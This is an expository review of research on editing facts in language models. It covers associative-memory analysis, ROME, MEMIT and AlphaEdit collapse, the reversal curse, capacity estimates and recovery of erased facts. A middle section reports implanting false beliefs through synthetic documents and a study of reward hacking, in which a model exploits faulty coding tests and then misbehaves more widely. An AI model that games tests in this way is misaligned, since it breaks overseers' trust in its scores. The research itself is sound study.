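Abdulla and colleagues checked the formula on artificial keys, some of which they grouped into 64 topics. The table gives results for 4,096 pairs and 1,024 dimensions, where the lower limit is 3.

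| Keys | Average squared cross-talk | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0 | 100% |
| Grouped by topic | 17.3 | 99.5% |
| Grouped by topic, with the average key subtracted | 10.2 | 100% |

Similar keys more than quadrupled the cross-talk but caused almost no extra wrong answers. The cross-talk is spread over 1,024 dimensions, and only the part that favours a particular wrong answer can cause an error.

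The memory had much less room for error when the keys it received were inexact. In another test, it held about 3,000 facts with similar keys and received noisy versions of those keys. Each question required a chain of two to four lookups, and the memory got about 2% of the questions right. A modern version of the Hopfield network, which gives far more weight to the best-matching keys, used the same keys and values and answered every question correctly. In both cases the memory held only up-to-date facts, so old answers did not cause the errors.

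An experimenter who has a record of a stored pair can delete it exactly by subtracting its outer product. The same analysis shows that this changes the output for any other key by the deleted value times the overlap between the two keys. Abdulla and colleagues deleted 50 pairs, one at a time, from memories holding 1,024. The median change in output was under 2%, the most similar key's output changed by up to 18% on average, and no answer changed.

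They also prove that if a fact is guaranteed to be decoded correctly, deleting another fact never removes that guarantee. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is so strict that it covered none of the facts with random values, even though the memory decoded at least 98% of them. All these keys were artificial. A trained language model also has no record of the separate terms in its weights, so nobody can subtract one exactly.

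### Two edits can be enough

Standard tests of editing in large models mostly use unrelated facts. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested edits to pairs of facts linked by a third. One edit changed the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the next made German the language Shakespeare wrote in. The third fact, that *Hamlet* is a notable work by Shakespeare, should have stayed the same.

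With ROME, the second edit lowered the probability of this third, linking fact by 70% on average in GPT-2 XL and by 81% in GPT-J. Fine-tuning lowered it by about 90% in both models, and MEMIT lowered it by 25% in GPT-2 XL and 65% in GPT-J. Large losses are expected in ROME and MEMIT because the linking fact shares a subject with one of the edits, and therefore a key. These losses would hardly show up in a test on thousands of unrelated facts.

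Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried to undo edits by restoring the old answer with a second edit, but the models did not return to their original behaviour. Afterwards, for instance, a model was less able to give both Scranton and America as Joe Biden's birthplace. In a linear memory, reversing an edit restores the matrix exactly if the second edit targets the original output vector. But editing methods search for a vector that produces the old answer, and this may not be the original one. A vector that strongly favours one correct answer can suppress another that the model used to give.

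### Thousands of edits in large models

MEMIT can solve for a large batch of edits all at once, but edits that arrive one after another are harder. Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT leave a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of consecutive editing steps. According to Suresh and Hariharan, Gupta and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 as gradual and eventually catastrophic forgetting. The fading memory described above behaves in much the same way, but is far too simple to predict when a language model will fail.

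AlphaEdit delayed the failure considerably. In its original tests, general abilities stayed largely stable up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed this and continued to 10,000 edits, in batches of 100. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact as a percentage.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
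| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The test compares only the old and new answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored near 50%, including on the rephrased prompts and the neighbouring facts.

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. Its score at 10,000 edits covers all the edited facts, including the first 5,000. To score 97.8% overall, it must have given the new answer for at least 95% of those first 5,000, even though it had supposedly lost about half of them. The later batches contained other facts, and AlphaEdit is designed to preserve earlier edits but doesn't teach them again. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error. If the error is in GPT-J's result at 5,000 edits, the other models' similar results at that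 point are also in doubt.

Llama 3 8B also declined on other tests. Its score on MMLU exam questions fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, its score fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1, with the sharpest drop after about 5,000 edits. The model also became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, remained stable on several general tasks while its CounterFact score was no better than guessing, so a model can lose its edits without losing its other abilities.

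The method also failed on some newer models well before 5,000 edits. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% for Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that efficacy fell on Gemma because the model rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the position's vector, while AlphaEdit searches for the new value as if the output were added unchanged.

After 2,000 edits, even models that scored well on the probability tests often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found an error in the original code for generating text, but correcting it did not fix the edited models' output. They could not determine whether the editing or the rest of the code caused the problem.

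### Growing weights

Collapse may have another cause besides overlap between keys. A long run of updates can make the entries of the edited matrix larger, and the layer's output could then grow enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute. This would damage grammar and reasoning as well as facts. Interference between particular facts explains such broad damage less easily.

In the fading memory, the weights stop growing because the new values have a fixed length. In a language model, they may keep growing, because as the model deteriorates, the search for a new value may need longer and longer vectors to force the desired answer. The results of *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* are consistent with damage from both growth and overlap, because protecting the strongest directions in the weights limits growth and also reduces interference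 along those directions. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could scale the edited matrix back to its original norm after each batch. If the model then kept its general abilities but still lost facts, growth would explain the loss of general abilities and overlap would explain the loss of facts.

### Why frequent facts are harder to remove

How well a fact withstands an edit also depends on how often it appeared in the training data. Much of the work on this concerns unlearning, which means training a model to stop giving certain facts without teaching it new answers. Frequently repeated facts tend to be harder to unlearn. In real text, frequent facts also differ from rare ones in many other ways, so *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) studies the effect of frequency in language models of several sizes, trained from scratch on invented biographies, some of which are repeated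 more often than others. The experimenters make the models unlearn information from both the more and the less frequent biographies, then ask about it again.

How often a pair appears in training should matter even when the network stores only that pair. The training steps shrink as the network learns the pair but never quite stop, so repetition keeps widening the decoding margin.

The simplest form of unlearning runs the same training in reverse. Its first steps are as small as the last training steps, so removing a pair takes about as many steps as storing it did. Removing a pair seen 1,000 times therefore takes about ten times as many steps as removing one seen 100 times. Training on a new answer is much less sensitive to frequency, because the model gives that answer almost no probability at first, which makes the early steps large. If there are two possible answers and the margin grows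 with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, changing the answer for the more frequent pair takes only about 1.4 times as many steps.

By the same reasoning, rare facts have the narrowest margins, so they should be the first to disappear as edits to other facts accumulate. An experimenter who tests mainly well-known facts would then underestimate the damage.

How easily a model loses a fact also depends on how it acquired it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares facts added by fine-tuning with facts from the original training in two models that process both images and text. During unlearning, accuracy on the added facts dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the original facts fell much more slowly. The original facts may have appeared more often in training or been more closely tied to other knowledge, and the comparison cannot separate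 these explanations. The difference still means that removing invented facts that were added to a finished model is a poor test of how hard it is to remove what the model learned originally.

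## Whether an edit reaches implied facts and removes the old answer

An edit can produce the right new answer and still fail in two ways. First, it may not change other facts that follow from the edited one. In the earlier example of Watts Humphrey's move to a Massachusetts employer, the model may still place him in Chicago. Second, the weights may still store the old workplace, even though the new answer is stronger. Either failure can occur without the other. For example, if the network stores the city separately, erasing every trace of the old workplace will not correct the city.

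### A fact and its reverse

The simplest implied fact is the edited fact reversed. If Paris is the capital of France, then France is the country whose capital is Paris. A linear associative memory contains enough information to answer in both directions. In the two-key memory used earlier, W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Looking up k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) gives the output (0.6, 1), for which B = (0, 1) is the highest-scoring answer. Swapping the rows and columns of W and multiplying by B gives (0.6, 0.8), which is k₂. But a network's layers multiply only by W, so the network needs a second entry with its own key to answer the reversed question. Editing the first entry does not change the second.

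Large language models behave as if they store the two directions of a fact separately. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the right name in 96.7% of cases when given the description, but the right description in 0.1% when given the name. For facts with the name first in training, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse. When tested in reverse, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

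Training on 30 wordings of each fact, along with facts about other people in both orders, did not teach the model to reverse the facts, and neither did a much larger dataset. Yet a model can easily reverse a fact given in its prompt. The failure therefore comes from what training stores rather than from an inability to reverse the relation.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them, giving 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the celebrity, it answered correctly for 33%, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning result, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each direction appeared in the training text, and the model may have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

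Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported the same failure a few days later, in early parts of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained networks from scratch on invented biographies, which ruled out influence from earlier training. They also found that a network that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about the person. Training on varied wordings largely solved that problem but did not help with reversed questions.

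Later work traced much of the reversal problem to training, in which most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns to fill in blanks from the text around them, compared with zero for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Backward training gives the network the second entry but doesn't teach it to infer one direction from the other.

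A small network can learn that inference under some conditions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained transformers with 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The training text stated all 36 relations for half the families. For the other half, it left out the 12 that named a mother or father, which follow from facts such as who is whose son and who is whose husband.

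All 27 networks learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could supply the missing ones. The difference depended partly on weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Every network trained with little weight decay did badly on the missing facts. With more, some networks were almost always right, but others trained at the same setting still did badly.

Kim and colleagues compared a network from each group. In the middle layers of the successful one, a single matrix M for each relation could score whether a subject s and an object o belonged together:

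score(s, o) = sᵀMo

Such a matrix makes logical links easy to express. Swapping its rows and columns gives the reverse relation, and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives "father". Choosing relatives by this score was right more than 95% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing within the family. In this network, editing one fact also changed its reverse and other facts that followed from it. In the other network, the edit changed the fact itself but not the related facts.

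Two networks are too few to establish that the matrices caused the edits to spread. Still, the comparison shows that a transformer can store facts so that editing one also changes the facts that follow from it. The families with missing facts probably mattered, because they made the rule useful to the network. For Iofinova and Alistarh's nested table, the training text stated every implied fact, and edits almost never reached those facts.

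### What ought to change

A reversed family relation follows with certainty from an edit, but many other consequences are only probable. For example, Humphrey could work in Massachusetts and live somewhere else. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have tried to solve the editing problem without defining it. They list 12 open problems, several of which come from the philosophy of belief revision, the study of how a rational person should change their mind.

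Implied facts are hard to test partly because a new fact can be consistent with several conclusions. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. The edit doesn't determine which, so a benchmark has no clear right answer to check. The proper conclusion can also depend on what the model already believes, which the benchmark writer usually doesn't know.

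An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also doesn't indicate who is making it, though a model should probably accept a correction from its developers and resist the same claim from a stranger. Most benchmarks replace true answers with false ones, although the main practical purpose of editing is to correct errors. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting an error, so high scores on these benchmarks may overstate how well a method repairs mistakes.

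More fundamentally, a language model may not have one set of beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many authors who disagree, and it may reproduce different authors' claims in different contexts. If so, when an edit fails to carry over to a new context, the cause may be the model rather than the editing method.

### A small model and an exact reasoner

Hase and colleagues then built an artificial world in which the right response to an edit is known. They used 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences. The world has five pairs of relations, and in each pair one relation affects the other. For example, a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely. Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text until it had memorised over 90% of the facts.

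They compared it with a Bayesian reasoner, a calculation that updates probabilities exactly according to the evidence. The reasoner counts sentences. For a given subject and relation, the probability of an object is

(1 + sentences naming that object) / (possible objects + all sentences about that subject and relation)

An edit counts as up to 1,000 extra sentences supporting the new object. To predict a person's occupation, the reasoner takes the usual occupations of students from each place the person might have studied and weights them by how likely the person is to have studied there. Suppose an edit makes the reasoner 95% sure that someone attended a university where 60% of students become politicians, compared with 10% elsewhere. The probability that this person is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 58%.

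Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with rank-one LoRA and generated 5,000 test cases. The table shows how often the transformer's answers agreed with the reasoner's.

| Fact tested | All edits, before | All edits, after | Edits that should change the implied answer, before | The same edits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| The implied fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
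| The edited relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| The implied relation for another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

On the usual tests, these edits always succeeded and left other subjects almost untouched. But when an edit should have changed the implied answer, the transformer almost never gave the reasoner's answer. In those cases, the average gap between the transformer's and the reasoner's probabilities for the implied fact grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

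The 1% figure depends on an unusual feature of this world. Each time the text mentions the occupation of someone whose place of education is known, the generator picks a new occupation at random from those typical of that place. The reasoner is therefore right to predict the occupation from the education alone. In real life, if reliable sources say that someone is an architect, a correction to where she studied is no reason to doubt them. So a transformer that fails this test by keeping an occupation it has read many times may still be behaving sensibly by ordinary standards.

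The experiment also used only one editing method and a small network that, even before editing, had not properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. After an edit, the network could give a high probability to a sentence but not to the same sentence followed by "is true". Larger models might do better, and Hase and colleagues offer the test partly as a way to find out.

### Chains of edited facts in large models

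Benchmarks for large models mostly avoid the problem of uncertain consequences by testing facts that must change after an edit. RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests facts that follow directly from an edit. MQuAKE, from the same year, uses questions that combine several facts. In one case, one edit makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom, and another makes Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state. The model then has to name the head of state of Santos's country. Hase and colleagues say the results on both benchmarks agree with their own, since edited models give inconsistent answers there too.

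Recent scores on MQuAKE are still low. Cai and colleagues tested eight methods on 3,000 cases in LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model with a separate lookup memory. When the model had to answer immediately, no method scored above 10% for any number of linked facts. When the model could reason in writing first, EngramEdit did much better than the other methods.

| Facts to combine | EngramEdit | Best other method |
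|---|---|---|
| Two | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Three | 20.1% | 4.6% |
| Four | 15.1% | 9.7% |

EngramEdit answered about 25% of all cases correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning, the next best method, about 8.5%. Writing out the steps helps because each step names the subject of the next fact, so the model can look up the edited memory, but only if the edit works in the wording the model generates. MoEEdit, which had 99.1% efficacy on single facts from CounterFact, scored below 1% on every group of questions with written reasoning.

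EngramEdit's MQuAKE scores are much lower than its success on single facts suggests. It passed 97% of the rephrasing tests on CounterFact. If it recalled each fact in a chain that reliably, it would answer about 94% of two-fact questions and 89% of four-fact questions. MQuAKE's stricter scoring, which requires the model to write the exact answer, may explain part of the gap. Some errors may also come from unedited facts or faulty reasoning. Testing the model on the same kind of question before any edits would show how much of the gap the editing causes.

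### Training on documents that assume the new fact

If a network stores each consequence separately, an editor can try to teach it the consequences along with the fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the new fact were true, and researchers train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs. One was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

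One study used 24 false facts to compare training on documents with AlphaEdit and with prompts that asserted the fact. In some tests, the model had to apply the fact without being asked about it, such as when writing a recipe page or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. In others, it had to defend the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly on both kinds of test. Prompted models applied the fact in indirect tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents usually did well on both, and reasoning for longer did not make them reject the false fact.

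The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it changes one short statement at a time, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each fact's background story into many such statements. The story also included consequences of the false fact, so the documents may have stated some of what looked like inference. But some effects went far beyond the obvious. For example, a model trained to believe in a different law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

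Plausibility made a large difference. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separated most implanted falsehoods from true statements. It failed for the most plausible ones, such as invented events from after the model's training data ended.

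*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its early experiments, with about 4,600 documents per belief, reliably changed the answers to direct questions but often had no effect on practical tasks. The smaller number of documents may be one reason.

The training can also damage other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on standard exams held up. The researchers also trained a single model to accept any fact that appears in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated new facts as true in 86% of simple questions without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9% before training. It also kept most of its ability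 to tell real things from invented ones, but it abandoned the new facts more easily when challenged than models trained on one fact each.

A change that passes all these tests may still be shallow. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable prevents this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

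The trained model expressed this view and defended it under pressure. But after it learned to exploit faulty coding tests, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions. The model did not already have this association, and learning to exploit the tests then produced those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can predictably add a new association but does not easily override an old one. They studied an attitude, so the result may not apply to facts such as baking temperatures. But it suggests that an old association can survive even when the model's answers contradict it.

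### Recovering the old answer

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked directly for old facts that survived editing. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in GPT-2 XL and in two newer models with 3 and 7 billion weights. After the edits, the models preferred the old answer in at most about 7% of cases. They then used 3,000 edits to identify, for each model and method, a small set of weights in the edited layer that the edits seemed to depend on. These sets contained between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights.

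Switching off these weights also reversed edits that were not used to choose them. On 1,700 such edits, the models again ranked the original answer above the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases. In 60% to 78%, their top answer was the same as before editing, which is stronger evidence because the old answer had to outrank every alternative. The weights were chosen without these facts, so the old answers must have come from the edited models. This kind of edit is therefore a poor way to remove private information from a model whose weights are public.

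ROME replaces the edited layer's output for the edited key. Even if that layer no longer holds the old answer, other layers may still supply it once the signal for the new answer weakens.

Holmov and colleagues think the new answer outscores the original because it attracts too much attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added about 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it had added to the original answer's. Later attention layers carried this strong signal forward, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. Switching off the chosen weights removed the excess. When those weights stayed off during new ROME edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

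These results show that the edits depend on the chosen weights, but the role of attention is less certain. Removing a strong signal also removes any attention it attracts, whether or not the edit depended on it. A more direct test would leave the edit in place and force the later attention layers to use their original patterns. ROME's formula may also explain why one set of weights works for so many facts, because it multiplies every key by the same inverse covariance matrix, which may concentrate different updates on the same neurons.

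Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why edits fail to reach related facts. It can't be the whole explanation, because a network that stores a consequence separately will keep it even if the edit completely erases the old fact. Li and colleagues tested pairs of edits that illustrate the difference between erasing a fact and updating its consequences. One edit makes Jacques the husband of Marie, and the next makes Maurice the wife of Jacques. The second edit implies that Jacques is now Maurice's husband and no longer Marie's.

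In GPT-J, ROME's second edit changed the probability of the outdated answer, that Marie's husband is Jacques, by less than 0.1%. Fine-tuning cut that probability by 97%, but the model still ranked the implied new fact above the outdated one in only 4% of cases. The 97% drop is also not good evidence that the model inferred the change, because fine-tuning lowered the probability of facts that should have stayed the same by a similar amount.

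## Which findings carry over to large language models

Edited language models often fail in the same ways as edited small networks. Facts implied by an edit don't get updated, old answers remain in the weights, and long runs of edits do lasting damage. These similarities don't prove that large models store facts the way small ones do, because two systems can fail alike for different reasons. Quantities that researchers can measure in both kinds of network are better evidence, and they have measured storage capacity most often.

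### Three estimates of capacity

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that transformers trained on invented biographies store about 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6. Iofinova and Alistarh calculated 0.65 for their small network. The three studies count both information and parameters differently.

Allen-Zhu and Li count the names of the people as well as their attributes. For N people, the stored information is

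N × log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀/e^p₂)

N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, which takes 47.6 bits to specify. The network's average losses on names and attributes are p₁ and p₂, so a correct answer counts in part when the network gives it only some probability. A perfect network has p₁ = ln N and p₂ = 0. With 100,000 people, it stores about 10.6 bits for each person's name and 47.6 for their attributes, or 5.8 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes about 2.9 million parameters.

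The networks had 1 million to 500 million parameters. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and those given at most 1.8 bits of facts per parameter learned nearly all of them. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each barely reduced capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained networks on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. If a network assigns probability p to a whole sequence, it has memorised 704 + log₂ p bits of it, or none if this is negative. Capacity is the highest total number of bits memorised across datasets of different sizes. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

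The parameter counts that Morris and colleagues list add up only if they include the embeddings. Embeddings then make up about 82% of the parameters in the smallest network and 8% in the largest listed, yet both networks store roughly 4 bits per parameter at 32-bit precision. Embeddings therefore seem to store about as much per parameter as the other weights.

Differences in training length probably explain part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 1,000 times, and when they presented it only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so each sequence in a dataset of 100,000 was presented about 20,000 times. Tan and colleagues repeated the random-sequence test by fine-tuning all the weights of a small transformer. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter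 after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

### Recounting the lowest estimate

Iofinova and Alistarh count 29 bits for each fact: 17 for the subject, 3 for the relation and 9 for the object. This makes about 21 million bits for 720,000 facts, but that total counts every subject six times, once for each relation. The facts form a complete table with a row for each subject and a column for each relation, so someone who knows the rows and columns needs only the contents of the cells. Each cell holds one of 400 objects, which takes 8.64 bits, so the whole table takes 6.2 million bits.

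Their ratio of 0.65 implies that they divided by about 32 million parameters, so they included the embeddings. In the original Pythia design, most parameters are embeddings for an English vocabulary. The artificial data use at most about 10,000 tokens, whose input and output embeddings take roughly 5 million parameters. With the 4.7 million in the blocks, only about 10 million parameters could have stored any facts. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out embeddings for unused tokens, so they count the smallest GPT-2 as 88 million parameters instead of 124 million.

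| Information counted | Divided by all parameters | Divided by the parameters in use |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, relation and object for every fact | 0.65 | about 2.1 |
| Objects only | about 0.2 | about 0.6 |

The number most comparable with Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits is in the bottom right corner. Including the subjects' names would raise it only to about 0.7, so the small network stored about a third as much as theirs. It saw each fact 460 times instead of 1,000, and Iofinova and Alistarh chose the size of the table for high accuracy rather than to maximize the total bits stored. The near-identical patching maps are only weak evidence that its storage was inefficient, because several relations can share the same layers without wasting space.

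### Measurements from 2026

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers that memorised random answers to short prompts. They counted only the answers, so their figure is close to the recounted figure for the table.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports an estimate of 0.5 to 1 bit memorized per parameter for random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. The sequences' frequencies followed a Zipf law, so most sequences were rare. During training of the 12-layer networks, the 10,000th most common sequence appeared only about 420 times. The estimate also counts only sequences that the network predicted with at least 90% accuracy.

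All these studies find or assume that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise every fact in the set. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little.

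Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which parameters the papers count. A network of width d has 12d² + 15d parameters outside its embeddings, and Basareh and colleagues count the embeddings separately. But their vocabulary grows with the number of facts, N, so the embeddings grow too. If d grows with the logarithm of N, the other parameters soon become too few to hold N random answers at any fixed precision, so the embeddings must hold the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues, who found a similar curve, showed that embeddings can do this. The result is compatible with a roughly fixed number of bits per parameter once the embeddings are included.

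### Capacity in larger models

Nobody can measure the total knowledge of a pretrained language model directly, so Tan and colleagues measured how much new information LoRA could add. Rank-1 LoRA stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 on their network of 2.2 million parameters. On three Pythia models it stored only 0.7 to 1.3 bits per trained parameter, after much shorter training than on the small network. Two of these models also started with worse predictions of the random data. Before LoRA training, Pythia-70M needed 1,958 bits to encode a random sequence that carries 704, because its predictions were suited to ordinary text. None of the new information counts as stored until training has removed that excess.

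Morris and colleagues tested their capacity estimate indirectly, through membership inference, guessing from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. Using small networks, they fitted a curve that predicts the success of these guesses from the ratio of capacity to dataset size. They then trained models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters on amounts of text for which the curve predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95, where random guessing scores 50. The larger model scored 54.6, 71.1 and 95.9, and the smaller one 53.4, 65.7 and 98.0. The curve carries over well at both ends and less well in the middle, where it is steepest.

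Estimates for real knowledge vary far more. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they think is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. In 2024, Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that the networks in that study were still improving at the training lengths used for the estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose size is undisclosed, and cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Across that range, the estimated model size for the same amount of knowledge could differ by a factor of two.

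### Where to edit

In Iofinova and Alistarh's network, patching pointed to the first block, which was a good place to edit with ROME but not with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues had found an even weaker link between tracing results and editing success in GPT-J in 2023. They compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer for a given fact with how well an edit to that layer worked. The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer, regardless of the fact, was a much better predictor.

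Their result also weakens a common argument for localisation methods. Researchers often find a component that seems to store a fact, edit it, and treat a successful edit as confirmation that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues object that this test doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether that component is necessary, or whether editing another one would work better. Answering these questions requires editing other components too.

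In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B into three bands of eight. They used rank-8 LoRA to edit one band at a time, with the same number of trained parameters in each. They made 19,086 edits from zsRE, tested each one immediately, and reset to the original model after every 512.

| Layers edited | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
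| 1–8 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% | 63.1 |
| 9–16 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% | 69.3 |
| 17–24 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 67.3 |

Editing the middle band of layers gave the best balance between learning new answers and preserving unrelated facts. Editing the late layers taught the new answers slightly better but did much more harm to unrelated facts. But in Iofinova and Alistarh's network, full fine-tuning of the last block was among the best ways to preserve other facts, so advice about which layers to edit doesn't seem to carry over.

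This comparison has several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues changed only the attention layers, so the experiment doesn't show where edits to MLP layers work best. They gave every edit eight training steps at the same learning rate, and the early layers might have caught up if given more steps. Each edit also included training on the unrelated question used to test specificity, which inflates the specificity scores and makes the damage in the late layers more striking. Shi and colleagues didn't run causal tracing on the same facts, so their results can't show whether tracing would have picked the middle band.

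### How far the mechanism is understood

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the main stages of recall and found that a few early MLP layers add the sport to the vector at the last token of the athlete's name, from which a linear readout can recover it.

The study did not explain the central step, in which the neurons turn a name into a sport. The simple explanations it tested did not hold up, and it found no meaningful intermediate steps. There may be none, since nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball. Overlapping codes like those in the network for eight athletes would also be hard to recognise from single neurons. The study therefore supports the broad account of recall in early MLP layers, but it doesn't show that a large model uses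 any particular code found in small networks.

Later work has made more progress on small networks than on Pythia. The layers that Garcia and colleagues constructed come fairly close to trained ones in capacity. This narrows down the possible mechanisms but does not identify the one Pythia uses.

Experiments that swap weights give more direct evidence about which part of a network stores facts. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* describes one-layer networks that learned one set of random sequences and then a second set, which made them forget the first. Putting the old MLP weights back, but keeping the new attention weights, raised accuracy on the first set above chance. The MLP layers had therefore stored information about particular sequences, and the new attention weights could use it.

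In a larger model, too, MLP layers store more per trained parameter than attention layers, though attention layers store some too. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA stored 2.27 bits per trained parameter on MLP layers and 0.53 on attention layers, a ratio of about 4.3, compared with 1.5 on Tan and colleagues' small network. Length of training may explain much of the difference. The Qwen run stopped at 16,000 steps, and the small network's ratio fell from 1.9 at that point to 1.5 by 256,000 steps.

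Attention layers can store facts when a network has no MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the MLP layers from their networks, which still reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact. With 100 presentations, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Facts that appear less often in a language model's training data may therefore depend more on its MLP layers than very common facts do.

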